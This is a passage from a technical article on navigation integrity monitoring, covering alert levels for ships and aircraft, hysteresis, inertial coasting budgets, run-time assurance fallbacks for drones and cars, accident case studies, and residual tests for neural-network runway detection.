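| Red | Limits exceeded, or a failure "resulting in loss of control or position" | Start emergency procedures |

In the guidance's worked example, green requires three position references using two technologies. An alarm or unexplained behaviour in any of them means blue, and having only one reference left means yellow. Drifting more than 3 m from the set position also means blue, and more than 5 m means yellow.

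A ship at yellow may still be in the right position, but its crew stops work because one more failure could move it. A protection level doesn't cover this risk, because it bounds the present error, not the error that would follow if a sensor failed in the next minute. A vehicle that needs several minutes to finish or abandon a task should therefore count its remaining references and also compute a bound.

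The crew usually sets the level by hand. Kongsberg's *DP Status System* has a control panel for this and repeats the level as lights and sounds around the ship. It also has an automatic option when connected to Kongsberg's own positioning system.

The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) publishes anonymous accounts of failures on these ships. In IMCA's *Configuration* (2021), a vessel was operating a remotely controlled underwater vehicle in the North Sea, in waves of about four metres. The ship's control system rejected two of its four satellite position references, then the other two, and finally both acoustic ones, leaving only a mathematical model of the ship's motion to hold position. The crew recalled the underwater vehicle and raised a yellow alert, and nothing was damaged.

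All four receivers had been using corrections from a single source, which failed for just over an hour. Two gyrocompasses took speed and latitude from those receivers and stopped working without them. During a calibration, a survey team had connected the acoustic systems to the same two gyrocompasses, and nobody had told the operators. The ship had six references, but they all depended on one correction signal, so it should not have been green even before the failure. After the failure it had no references. The Marine Technology Society's example doesn't list that case, but red would have been defensible.

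A second crew ignored its guidelines. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 02-24* (2024) describes a drilling unit with four thrusters working beside a platform. Engineers asked for one thruster to be stopped to investigate a noisy cooling pump. Under the unit's guidelines this meant yellow, and the master should have stopped work and left the 500 m safety zone, but the unit stayed and kept working. About half an hour later, a power failure stopped two more thrusters, and the unit had to hold position on the last one while crews disconnected its equipment. The fault was in propulsion, not navigation, but the yellow level was meant to give the crew that half-hour to stop work and leave.

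### Cockpit alerts

Aviation sorts alerts by how quickly the crew must respond. According to the US Department of Transportation (2013), a warning requires the crew to be aware and respond immediately, while a caution requires them to be aware immediately and respond later. An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response. Warnings and cautions must attract attention through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing.

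The rule that the FAA (2022) reproduces sets colours by alert class. Warnings are red, cautions are amber or yellow, and advisories can be any colour except red or green. For helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Warning, caution, and advisory lights* reserves green for lights that indicate safe operation. A green light therefore means that something is safe, and the absence of an alarm isn't enough to justify showing it.

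A navigation level doesn't translate directly into one of these classes. Losing the protection level in cruise might be a caution, because the crew has time to find another source, but the same loss 200 feet above a runway would need an immediate response.

### Two rules proposed in 2026

*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a positioning service for road tunnels, where satellite signals don't reach. A fibre-optic cable would detect the vibrations of passing vehicles, and cameras would match each vibration to a vehicle. The service would report its state as "nominal" when the protection level is within the alert limit and the checks pass, "degraded" when the protection level exceeds the limit or some of the evidence is missing, and "fallback" when the vehicle's identity, the timing or the protection level itself is invalid.

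Identity matters because the service tracks many cars at once. If it swaps two of them, each receives an accurate position for the other car. The proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results.

Hu and colleagues, whose error bound for satellite and inertial navigation came up earlier, tested a similar rule in Hong Kong. Their monitor reports "alert" if there is no valid bound or the bound reaches an alert limit, "warning" if only an auxiliary check fails, and "normal" otherwise. They set the alert limits at 15 m horizontally and 30 m vertically. They tested the rule on two drives, one covering 21.8 km of ordinary road and the other 4.5 km of dense streets where buildings blocked nearly 70% of the sky.

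The two rules treat the same conditions differently. The last two columns give the number of seconds that each condition lasted in Hu and colleagues' data:

| Condition | Urban rule | Tunnel rule | First drive | Dense streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound within limits, checks pass | Normal | Nominal | 1,138 | 311 |
| Bound within limits, auxiliary check fails | Warning | Not assigned | 12 | 0 |
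| Bound valid but too wide | Alert | Degraded | 160 | 930 |
| Position available, no valid bound | Alert | Fallback | 1 | 21 |
| No position | No level | Fallback | 0 | 231 |

The urban rule hardly ever used its middle level. Its main auxiliary check compares the combined position with one calculated from satellites alone, and gives a warning when they differ by more than 25 m, which is larger than the 15 m alert limit. Hu and colleagues don't count the check as independent because both positions use the same satellite measurements. A warning doesn't change the bound or withdraw the position, so by the test of permitted actions it is only a log entry.

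The tunnel rule would have put 1,090 seconds of the two drives in its middle level. That level is useful only if a car can do something safe with a bound wider than 15 m. The rule also doesn't cover the case where a check fails while the bound is valid and within the limit.

An alert doesn't show that the error is large. On the first drive, the horizontal error never exceeded 11.7 m while the bound was valid, so the true error was within the limit during all 160 alerts for a wide bound, although the monitor couldn't confirm this. Every valid bound in both drives contained the true error. But successive errors were so similar that Hu and colleagues estimated that the data amounted to only 9 to 44 independent samples, depending on the drive and direction, which is far too few to show that the risk is as low as 10⁻⁷.

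### Keeping the level from flickering

Both rules assign a level from the current evidence. On Hu and colleagues' first drive, one failed residual test withdrew the bound for one second. A protection level that fluctuates around a limit would similarly switch the vehicle between two modes every few seconds.

The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using a stricter threshold for leaving a bad level than for entering it. Designers often add a minimum dwell time, so that the level can improve only after the evidence has been good for a while. For the ferry in the harbour channel, with one reading per second, the rules could be:

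- Enter yellow as soon as the protection level exceeds 5 m. Return to green after three successive readings below 4 m.
- Enter red as soon as it exceeds 10 m or a check contradicts the estimate. Return to yellow after four successive readings below 8 m, with no failed checks.
- Never go directly from red to green. Start counting again after each change of level.

Here is an invented sequence in which every check passes:

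| Second | Protection level | Without memory | With these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 m | Green | Green |
| 2 | 5.2 m | Yellow | Yellow |
| 3 | 4.8 m | Green | Yellow |
| 4 | 5.1 m | Yellow | Yellow |
| 5 | 4.7 m | Green | Yellow |
| 6 | 10.4 m | Red | Red |
| 7–8 | 7.6, 7.2 m | Yellow | Red |
| 9 | 8.3 m | Yellow | Red, count restarts |
| 10–11 | 7.0, 5.5 m | Yellow | Red |
| 12 | 3.9 m | Green | Red |
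| 13 | 3.8 m | Green | Yellow |
| 14–15 | 3.7, 3.6 m | Green | Yellow |
| 16 | 3.6 m | Green | Green |

The level changes four times instead of seven, and the ferry gets back to green four seconds later. All the delay is on the way back. Delaying entry to red would use up the time-to-alert, and the test thresholds already allow for false alarms. (Entry to yellow is immediate as well, because above 5 m the ferry no longer meets the conditions for normal operation.)

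A step fault soon stops showing in the innovations, so waiting doesn't prove that it has gone. A red level caused by a failed check should stay until other evidence clears it. Saad Saoud and colleagues would accept satellite positions after a tunnel only when several in a row agree with the prediction and the checks on map, motion, timing and equipment also pass. Those checks matter most if the satellite errors are correlated.

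IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 03-24* (2024) describes a sensor that gave wrong readings after an interruption. A crane blocked the laser beam between a ship and its target reflector. When the crane moved away, the laser locked onto another reflector at a similar distance and bearing, and the ship moved 4.5 m in response. The same thing happened each time the crew repeated the test, until they deselected the laser when it lost the reflector and reselected it only once it was stable.

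Restoring equipment can also cause a new fault. In IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin 04/23* (2023), a ship lost a generator beside an oil platform, went to yellow and began to leave. Before it was clear of the safety zone, technicians reconnected the generator, which the ship's guidelines had forbidden, and the voltage spike blacked out half the ship's power system. The Marine Technology Society advises going to yellow before reinstating any failed equipment, even if the ship has coped well without it.

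### When monitors disagree

A vehicle may have a residual test, a terrain check and a withheld camera, each with its own verdict. The cautious way to combine the verdicts is to publish the worst one, but this also combines their false alarms. If three monitors each raise one false alarm per 1,000 hours, at different times, the combined monitor raises one about every 333 hours.

Voting reduces false alarms. If three independent monitors each detect 90% of faults, a two-out-of-three vote detects 97.2% of them, compared with 99.9% if any one monitor can raise the alarm. Those figures assume that all three can detect the same faults. If satellite positioning drifts and only the camera can reveal it, the other two monitors will always outvote the camera. Voting therefore suits monitors that measure the same thing, but taking the worst verdict is better for monitors that look for different faults.

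A weak monitor, such as the test for jitter in the estimated velocity, could raise the level to yellow but no higher, so that red would require stronger evidence.

When the references split evenly, the monitor shouldn't choose between them. In another case that IMCA reports, a diving vessel had two satellite references and two acoustic ones in 25 m of water, shallow enough to make acoustic positions unreliable. The pairs began to drift apart. The operator recalibrated one of the satellite references, which removed it from the calculation and gave the faulty acoustic pair more weight, so the ship followed the acoustic pair. Over the next 40 minutes the crew recalibrated all four references, and the ship ended up 40 m out of position. It also carried two taut-wire systems, which measure position from the angle of a weighted cable to the seabed and could have shown which pair was right.

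### Evidence that has expired

A verdict is only as recent as its evidence. Suppose an independent fix gives the ferry a protection level of 3 m, and the bound grows by 0.2 m each second until the next fix. The time for which a level remains valid is

$$T_{\text{valid}} = \frac{AL - PL_0}{d}$$

where $PL_0$ is the protection level at the last fix and $d$ is its growth rate. In the harbour channel, green expires after 10 seconds and yellow after 35.

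The monitor should send this expiry time with the verdict, as Saad Saoud and colleagues propose for their tunnel service. If the monitor's computer then crashes, the receiving software won't keep acting on the last green message. The expiry time must be counted from when the sensor made its measurement, because a monitor can send new messages ten times a second that all repeat an old result.

### Unmonitored is not green

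Once the evidence has expired, or if there was never enough of it, the vehicle is unmonitored. The monitor should publish this as a separate state with its own symbol. Carelessly written software could easily report green instead, because no test has failed. Red isn't quite accurate, because nothing indicates a fault. The designers should decide for each task whether to treat the unmonitored state as yellow or red.

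The time for which a vehicle may continue unmonitored depends on how often its estimator fails. With one dangerous fault per 10,000 hours and a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷ for the task, the limit is

$$t = \frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-4}\ \text{per hour}} = 10^{-3}\ \text{hours} = 3.6\ \text{seconds}$$

and that uses the whole budget. A task with a permitted risk of 10⁻⁵ could continue for six minutes.

The display matters too. IMCA describes a supply vessel beside an offshore installation that was using two satellite references, a radar and a laser. A series of waves pushed the ship so quickly that all four measurements differed from the estimate by more than 5 m, and the software rejected them all within seconds, although they were correct. According to the operator, the screen still seemed to show the references as online, and only one line of alarms was visible at a time. The operator waited for the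 thrusters to respond while the ship drifted away, with the system relying only on its estimated position, then took manual control and steered clear.

Cockpit rules address a similar problem by requiring the aircraft to show clearly when the crew has suppressed a faulty alert. A team advising the FAA met fifteen times before recommending a policy on failure flags, the marks that appear on a pilot's main display when information is no longer valid.

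### Does yellow help, or only postpone the decision?

Yellow helps if the vehicle can finish its restricted action before the level turns red. In the harbour channel, a bound that grows at 0.2 m/s takes 25 seconds to go from 5 m to 10 m. If the ferry can stop safely in 15 seconds, yellow gives it enough time. If it can only reach safety by leaving the channel, which takes a minute, the bound will grow by 12 m. No yellow threshold is low enough to give the ferry that minute, so it must have a second reference before it enters.

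Even a planned manoeuvre can use up the margin. IMCA's *DP Event Bulletin* (2021) describes a vessel that went to blue status before turning through 180 degrees. After only 35 degrees, it was approaching its yellow limit. The crew adjusted the controls, but the vessel drifted up to 42 m from its intended position, past its red limit of 40 m.

A sudden fault may go straight from green to red, while a slow one can leave a vehicle at yellow for so long that the crew gets used to it. Before the supply vessel lost its references, it had repeatedly drifted 3 to 5 m, which would have been blue in the Marine Technology Society's example. The crew accepted the drift because it would carry the ship away from the installation.

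Nobody has measured how often yellow prevents an accident on these ships. IMCA's *News in brief from the DP Committee* (2025) lists 227 reports received so far for 2025, 67 of them classed as incidents, but companies choose what to report, and a crew that stopped work in good time may have little to write about. The published cases suggest that yellow fails when people can stay in it indefinitely or cancel it early. A designer can prevent the first by giving yellow a time limit, after which the vehicle must begin to leave unless it meets the conditions for green again.

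## What should the vehicle do when the estimate can no longer be trusted?

A vehicle at red, or one that has used up its time at yellow, needs a response that works with the navigation it still has. Engineers call a planned step down to a simpler or slower mode *graceful degradation*. Nayak and Barth give the example of a connected car that can no longer determine its position within the lane. It could leave automated junction control, which needs that precision, and keep a function that only adjusts its speed as it approaches the junction.

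### What each fallback still needs

The table lists the usual responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Navigation it still needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the suspect source | Enough healthy sources for a valid error bound | The monitor can't tell which source is wrong |
| Slow down and widen margins | A position with a wider but valid bound | The bound itself is in doubt |
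| Switch to a simpler estimator | A sensor that the fault has not affected | Both estimators use the faulty sensor |
| Coast on inertial sensors | A correct starting position, velocity and attitude | The error outgrows the limit, often within seconds |
| Hold or stop | For a drone, attitude and velocity; for a car, very little | Strong wind; a live traffic lane |
| Land or pull over | Height and attitude, or the position of the road edge | People below; no hard shoulder |
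| Hand over to a person | Information from outside the failed estimate | Too little time; a display that shows the same wrong position |

Many drones respond to trouble by flying back to their launch point, but this does not work as a fallback when the position estimate has failed, because the drone relies on that estimate to find its way back. If the estimate is 200 m out, the drone will come down 200 m from the launch point and may hit something on the way. The US Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a bulletin for government flight crews, warns that interference can disable a drone's return-to-home function along with its geofencing, obstacle avoidance and autonomous navigation.

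*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes software that NASA engineers wrote for an eight-rotor research drone. Before the autopilot carries out a fallback command, a small program checks that the data the maneuver depends on is valid. It permits a hover only while the autopilot reports healthy navigation and velocity. Flying to an assigned landing point also requires valid coordinates for that point. The program permits an immediate landing from any state, so the drone lands immediately when satellite navigation fails. ArduPilot's default response is similar.

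A drone that lands without a position estimate needs clear space around it. Descending from 30 m at 1 m/s takes 30 seconds, and without a velocity measurement the drone can't correct for the wind. A 3 m/s wind could carry it up to 90 m in that time. A downward-facing camera that measures motion over the ground would let the drone correct most of that drift, even though it doesn't give a position.

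Slowing down is gentler, but only works while the error bound is valid. Suppose a vehicle has to stop for an obstacle marked on a map. It must start to react at a distance of

$$d = PL + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $PL$ is the protection level, $v$ the speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the braking deceleration. At 10 m/s, with a one-second reaction time, braking at 3 m/s² and a protection level of 2 m, the distance is 28.7 m. If the protection level grows to 12 m, the vehicle can keep the same distance by slowing to 7.4 m/s. Once the protection level exceeds 28.7 m, no speed is low enough. The formula doesn't apply to obstacles that the vehicle detects directly. A car whose radar measures the gap to the car ahead can brake for it without knowing where either of them is.

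Dropping a source or switching estimators often leaves the monitor with no independent data to check the estimate against. For example, if a drone's satellite receiver fails and the drone starts navigating by the camera reserved for the monitor, its estimate is no longer monitored. It should then use that estimate only to end the flight.

A person needs independent information too. A remote operator who sees only the drone's estimated position on a map will be misled in the same way as the autopilot.

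### How long can a vehicle coast?

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so coasting on them is possible almost anywhere. The difficulty is that the vehicle has to integrate acceleration twice to get position. A constant accelerometer bias $b$ produces an error of

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,t^2$$

An accelerometer bias of one thousandth of gravity (0.0098 m/s²) causes a position error of 0.49 m after 10 seconds and 4.4 m after 30. A tilt error of 0.06 degrees has the same effect, because a thousandth of gravity is then measured as horizontal acceleration. A gyroscope bias makes the tilt grow, so the position error it causes increases with the cube of time. At 10 degrees per hour, it adds 8 cm in 10 seconds but 2.1 m in 30.

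Suppose a car has a lateral limit of 0.5 m, close to the figure for American freeways, and its estimate may already be 0.2 m off when the fault begins. That leaves 0.3 m for coasting. With the accelerometer bias alone, the time available is

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3}{0.0098}} \approx 7.8\ \text{s}$$

The 7.8 seconds start when the last trustworthy measurement arrives, so they include the time taken to detect the fault. If the monitor takes 2 seconds to raise the alarm and the software takes another 0.3 seconds to switch over, 5.5 seconds remain for stopping. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² stops in 5 seconds, just in time. At 20 m/s it needs 6.7 seconds, and the error could exceed the limit before the car has stopped. The designer would then have to reduce the speed, buy a better inertial unit or add another way to detect the lane.

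Wheel sensors help with longer gaps. If they overstate the speed by 1%, a car at 10 m/s accumulates 0.1 m of error along the road every second. This error is larger than the accelerometer's at first, but smaller after about 20 seconds.

### Starting again from before the fault

The budget assumes that coasting starts from a good estimate. By the time the alarm sounds, the faulty sensor may already have corrupted the velocity, attitude and bias estimates as well as the position. If the lateral velocity estimate is off by only 0.1 m/s, the remaining 0.3 m lasts 2.7 seconds instead of 7.8.

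The estimator can avoid this by regularly saving its complete state, including the covariance and biases, along with the raw inertial data. After an alarm, it returns to a state saved before the fault could have begun and replays the inertial data from there, leaving out the suspect sensor. The replay takes a fraction of a second, but the resulting position error is the same as if the vehicle had navigated on inertial data alone since that state was saved.

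Replaying inertial data from a saved state works for faults that the monitor catches quickly. In the earlier example of a 2 cm/s drift, the cumulative sum raised its alarm after 113 seconds, when the position was 2.1 m wrong. Replaying 113 seconds of inertial data with a bias of one thousandth of gravity would give an error of about 63 m. For slow faults, the replay also needs healthy measurements from other sensors. Otherwise the vehicle is better off with a second estimator that has never used the suspect sensor. A designer should work out how old the saved state has to be for each type of fault, and check that the vehicle can coast that long.

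### A simple controller behind a complex one

The mechanism that switches the vehicle from its normal software to the fallback must work even when the normal software doesn't. The *Simplex* design, which dates from the 1990s, has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was first intended to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them while those systems were running.

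The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still rescue the vehicle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that the safety of the switching rule depends on how well engineers have described the states from which that controller can recover. Call this set $\mathcal{R}$. When the position is uncertain, every position within the protection level must belong to it:

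$$\{x : |x - \hat{x}| \le PL\} \subseteq \mathcal{R}$$

For example, if a drone flies along a corridor 20 m wide and its simple controller needs 4 m to stop a sideways drift, the drone can recover anywhere within 6 m of the centre line. If the estimate is 1 m off centre and the protection level is 3 m, the true position is at most 4 m off centre and the complex controller can stay in control. If the protection level reaches 5 m, the true position could be 6 m off centre, so the monitor must switch to the simple controller at once, even though the estimate has not moved.

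Common-cause faults can defeat this arrangement too. If the monitor and both controllers use the same wrong position, the monitor won't trigger a switch, and switching wouldn't help. The simple controller therefore needs its own source of navigation data, or a task that requires almost no navigation, such as landing on the spot.

ASTM has turned the design into a standard for drones, F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) calls the method *run-time assurance*, the unverified part the "complex function", and the fallback the "recovery function". A separate input manager checks the data before the safety monitor uses them. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning of the group that revised the standard and note that the complex function can be a sensor fusion algorithm, so the scheme also fits a state estimator.

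Their most useful rule, on coverage, is that every point of the intended operation must have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid the operation there. A drone that depends on GPS might meet this rule over farmland, where it can land almost anywhere, but it would not meet it over a crowded square, however good its monitor was.

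The standard's first edition, from 2017, also distinguished response time from recovery time, which designers easily confuse. Response time runs from the sensor inputs until the recovery function activates. The coasting budget has to cover the recovery time, which runs until the aircraft is certain to stay within its limits and so includes the aircraft's motion and any human reaction.

### What the flight tests showed

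NASA's Safeguard is a small device that runs separately from a drone's autopilot and keeps the drone inside its permitted area. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes three boundaries. The hard boundary is the edge of the permitted area. The terminate boundary lies inside it by a distance $\varepsilon$, the farthest the drone could travel after Safeguard ended the flight, and the warning boundary lies further in, at a multiple of $\varepsilon$. Safeguard sends a warning to the autopilot, which can turn the drone away. It sends the terminate signal to a separate mechanism that can cut the motors or release a parachute.

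Much of the buffer depends on the drone's speed. A drone that loses power at a height of 30 m falls for about 2.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. In that time it travels 20 m horizontally at 8 m/s, but only 5 m at 2 m/s. The buffer would also have to cover any error in Safeguard's own position. To avoid relying on GPS alone, Young and colleagues added a positioning system that uses local ground transmitters.

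In one series of tests, a drone crossed the same boundary many times while Safeguard was not connected to its controls. Safeguard raised no false alarms and missed no crossings. In another test, the drone flew at 8 m/s towards a no-fly zone above a road junction, and the warning made it turn away three times. Young and colleagues then simulated an autopilot that ignored every command. The drone flew past the warning boundary, and the terminate signal made it land before it reached the zone. NASA (2020) later deliberately ended the flights of two drones to measure how they fell and improve predictions of the fall.

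Ancel and colleagues tested a broader system that included Safeguard. In 61 flights the system only logged what it would have done, and in 54 more it could command the autopilot. They describe two of those 54 flights in detail, with ten interventions in total. Virtual buildings, virtual crowds and a low battery triggered the interventions, and none involved a loss of navigation. The autopilot changed mode almost immediately in nearly all cases.

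The tests are good evidence that an independent computer can take command of an ordinary autopilot in time, but they provide much less evidence about navigation faults. The satellite monitor in Ancel and colleagues' system checked the number of satellites and the quality of their geometry against fixed limits, which a receiver locked onto false signals could easily meet. The pilot also took over after each intervention, so the tests did not show how the fallbacks would have ended. All the fallbacks were modes of the same autopilot, although Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a complete system would have an independent controller.

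One intervention shows a weakness in fixed priorities. The drone was flying between two virtual buildings, over a dense virtual crowd. The obstacle monitor recommended a hover, and the crowd monitor recommended an immediate landing. Landing had the higher priority, so the drone began to descend. A controlled descent is better than a fall, but flying clear of the crowd first might have been better still.

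### A crash after GPS was openly lost

Just after midnight on 14 May 2026, a Beech C90 air ambulance hit a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time and had announced this in advance. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events.

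The aircraft had left Roswell for Ruidoso to pick up a patient. At 00:00 the crew told the controller they had lost GPS and needed a heading, which the controller provided. They first requested a satellite-based approach, then changed to the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from the ground. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. Air traffic control asked the military to stop, and by 00:07:34 the aircraft's position broadcasts, which had become sparse, were back to their normal rate.

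At 00:08, about 31 miles from the airport, the crew reported "a visual on Ruidoso" and said they could continue visually. The controller cleared them for a visual approach, and the aircraft turned towards the airport. The Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, lay between the aircraft and the airport. The sky was clear, but there was no moon. At about 00:10 air traffic control told the military it could resume jamming, and the position broadcasts became sparse again. The aircraft descended, climbed a little from about 00:14:45, and struck the mountain at about 9,950 feet shortly after its last recorded position at 00:15:26.

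The medical plane's crew knew that GPS had failed and reported it, so a better integrity monitor would have given them no new information about that failure. Funk (2026) explains in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* that pilots take responsibility for avoiding terrain on a visual approach. The preliminary report doesn't establish how much of the mountain this crew could see. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told Funk that losing GPS should not mean losing an aircraft, "so there's got to be more to it than that".

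The investigation has not assigned a cause. It was still open on 5 August, according to Walsh (2026) in *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident*, and Funk wrote in June that the final report was due in 2027. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, calls interference a factor in the accident, but the NTSB has made no such finding.

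The preliminary report describes a backup with a hidden dependency. The instrument landing system did not need GPS, but the airport's automatic weather station was out of service, and the charts for both instrument approaches prohibit their use without a local altimeter setting. A planner who considered only what each approach needed for horizontal guidance would have listed as a backup an approach that the crew were not authorised to use.

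### When stopping is the hazard

Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop, but it may then be in the way. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat junctions with unlit signals as four-way stops, but some of them paused to request confirmation from remote staff, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. According to the company, the surge in requests delayed the replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

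A precautionary move to a safer stopping place can directly harm someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise later recalled the software so that its cars would remain stopped after such a collision.

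The Waymo and Cruise cases both matter for the choice of fallback, although neither began with a navigation fault. Waymo's cars all met the same problem at once, as every drone within range of a jammer would. If each drone follows a rule to land immediately, dozens could come down together across a city. The Cruise taxi's software misjudged its situation and chose a fallback that was dangerous, though it would have been reasonable had the software been right.

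Pulling over also takes longer than stopping in the lane. A car with 5.5 seconds of coasting left may have time to brake but not to cross two lanes to the hard shoulder. The car could follow the road markings by camera, which doesn't require a position on the map. If it can't, the designer should limit it to roads where stopping in the lane is acceptable, or make it leave the motorway while the level is still yellow.

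### What should restore trust?

An alarm that has stopped is weak evidence of recovery, as with step faults and spoofed receivers. In New Mexico, the aircraft's position broadcasts returned to their normal rate for just under three minutes before they became sparse again. A system that resumed using GPS as soon as the signal returned would soon have lost it again.

The evidence also has more to overcome than it did before the alarm. Suppose the chance of a fault was originally one in 10,000, and that half of all alarms are real. After an alarm, the chance of a fault is 50%. Now give the system a check that a healthy estimator always passes and a faulty one passes one time in ten. After $n$ independent passes, the chance that the fault is still there is

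$$P(\text{fault} \mid n\ \text{passes}) = \frac{0.1^n}{1 + 0.1^n}$$

One passed check reduces the probability that the estimate is still bad to 9%, and it takes four independent passes to bring it back to one in 10,000. If all four checks use the same receiver and miss the fault for the same reason, the probability stays at 9%. A single failed check was enough to withdraw the estimate because a needless stop usually does little harm. Restoring the estimate requires more evidence because a bad one would put the vehicle back in the situation that the alarm ended.

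In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the complex controller regains control only when the system is safe and stable. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers must prevent rapid switching back and forth between controllers. After a navigation fault, these conditions for switching back are necessary but not sufficient, because a drone hovering over an empty field is safe and stable even if its position estimate is still off by 200 m.

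The monitor should require the estimate to agree with a source that the fault could not have affected, such as a surveyed marker or a camera match with the terrain. The agreement should last longer than the errors take to change, and should hold while the vehicle turns and changes speed, because some bias errors don't show up in steady motion. The estimator should also restart with fresh bias estimates, because the old ones may carry the effects of the fault into the new solution.

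Ancel and colleagues' software sets stricter conditions for resuming the flight plan than for any fallback. To resume, it requires healthy navigation and velocity, valid waypoints and the pilot's permission. On one flight, a weak radio signal triggered the autopilot's own failsafe. The pilot put the drone into a hover, waited about a minute for the signal to recover, and let the drone return to the middle of its route before reconnecting the system that could override the autopilot.

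Even with good evidence, the vehicle should not be allowed to regain trust in its estimate an unlimited number of times. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard suggested treating repeated recoveries in one mission as a sign that the complex function was not working properly. A cautious version of this rule for navigation would allow one return to normal operation per trip. After a second alarm, the vehicle would finish the trip in its restricted mode and stay out of service until an engineer had found the cause.

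## Can a learned perception system be monitored in the same way?

Several of these fallbacks depend on a camera, for example to hold a drone steady over the ground or to keep a car between its lane markings. In many vehicles a neural network interprets the images. Engineers train the network by adjusting millions of internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of labelled examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. A monitor can still compute residuals, thresholds and bounds for those outputs, but the assumptions behind them are much harder to justify.

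### What changes with a neural network

Satellite operators keep fault records, but according to *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, no calibrated fault model exists for the points that a network finds in an image. A network can estimate its own uncertainty, but it learned to do so from the same images used to train it to find the points.

That uncertainty is least reliable when the vehicle most needs it. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that a network can be very confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data. *TRIM* (2026), a study of object detection by laser scanner, notes that a detector that overlooks an object may output nothing, leaving no confidence score to check.

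The fault may also lie in the scene rather than the vehicle. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, count it as a failure when a network runs as programmed on working hardware and still gives the wrong answer. If fog causes the fault, it can vanish when the car leaves the fog and return in the next fog bank. A spare camera running the same network would probably make the same mistake at the same time.

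Independence therefore matters at least as much as before. The table orders the possible checks by how much they share with the network, from most to least.

| Evidence | What it shares with the network | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| The network's confidence or internal values | Image, training and internal numbers | A confident mistake |
| Geometry of the network's outputs | The same, but it adds a surveyed map | Wrong points that fit together |
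| A second network on the same camera | The image, and often much of the training data | A scene that is hard for both |
| Simple statistics of the image | The image only | A mistake on an ordinary-looking image |
| Radar, satellite position or terrain map that the network never uses | Very little | Errors within the reference's own noise |

### Do the runway corners fit together?

Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford and Airbus's research centre A³, adapted the satellite receiver's residual test to a camera that locates an aircraft during landing. The method has five steps:

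1. The network takes an image of the runway and outputs the pixel coordinates of its four corners, with a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. A solver finds the aircraft's pose (its position and attitude) from which the surveyed corners would appear closest to those pixels. Uncertain coordinates count for less.
3. The software projects the surveyed corners back into the image from that pose.
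4. It measures how far each projected corner lies from the network's corner, divides by the standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
5. If the sum exceeds a chi-squared threshold, it rejects the image.

With four corners, the 1% threshold is 9.21, as for the three beacons.

The standard deviations in the first step come from the training. For one coordinate with error $e$ and predicted standard deviation $\sigma$, the training tries to minimise

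$$L = \frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\sigma$$

A large error with a small $\sigma$ makes the first term large, while an unnecessarily large $\sigma$ makes the second term large. If the error is 2 pixels, $L$ is lowest when $\sigma$ is also 2 pixels.

Valentin and colleagues used LARD, a public set of runway images, with 10,093 for training and 1,261 for validation. Their three networks had mean errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. The predicted uncertainties followed the real errors well, but Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing the uncertainties by about 20% for safety-critical use. If every $\sigma$ is too small by a factor of 1.2, the sum of squares grows by 44%, and a test designed for one false alarm in 100,000 images produces one in about 3,000.

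The fault test artificially reproduced, in every validation image, an error in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The resulting sums were clearly separate from the healthy ones because no aircraft pose could fit both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones. This is good evidence about one kind of fault at one size. The test didn't cover a failure to find the runway, since the images were already cropped around it.

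Like any residual test, this one can't detect wrong measurements that are consistent with each other. Suppose an airport has two identical parallel runways 200 m apart, and the network marks all four corners of the wrong one. The corners fit perfectly, so the residuals are small, but the position is wrong by 200 m. A satellite position accurate to 20 m would reveal the error. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as the pixel errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault when the correlation is perfect.

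### How wide is the error bound?

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, by an overlapping group, calculates how large an error could remain after the residual test has passed. For each component $j$ of the pose, the bound is

$$PL_j = \bar\lambda\,\max_S g_{S,j} + k\,\sigma_j$$

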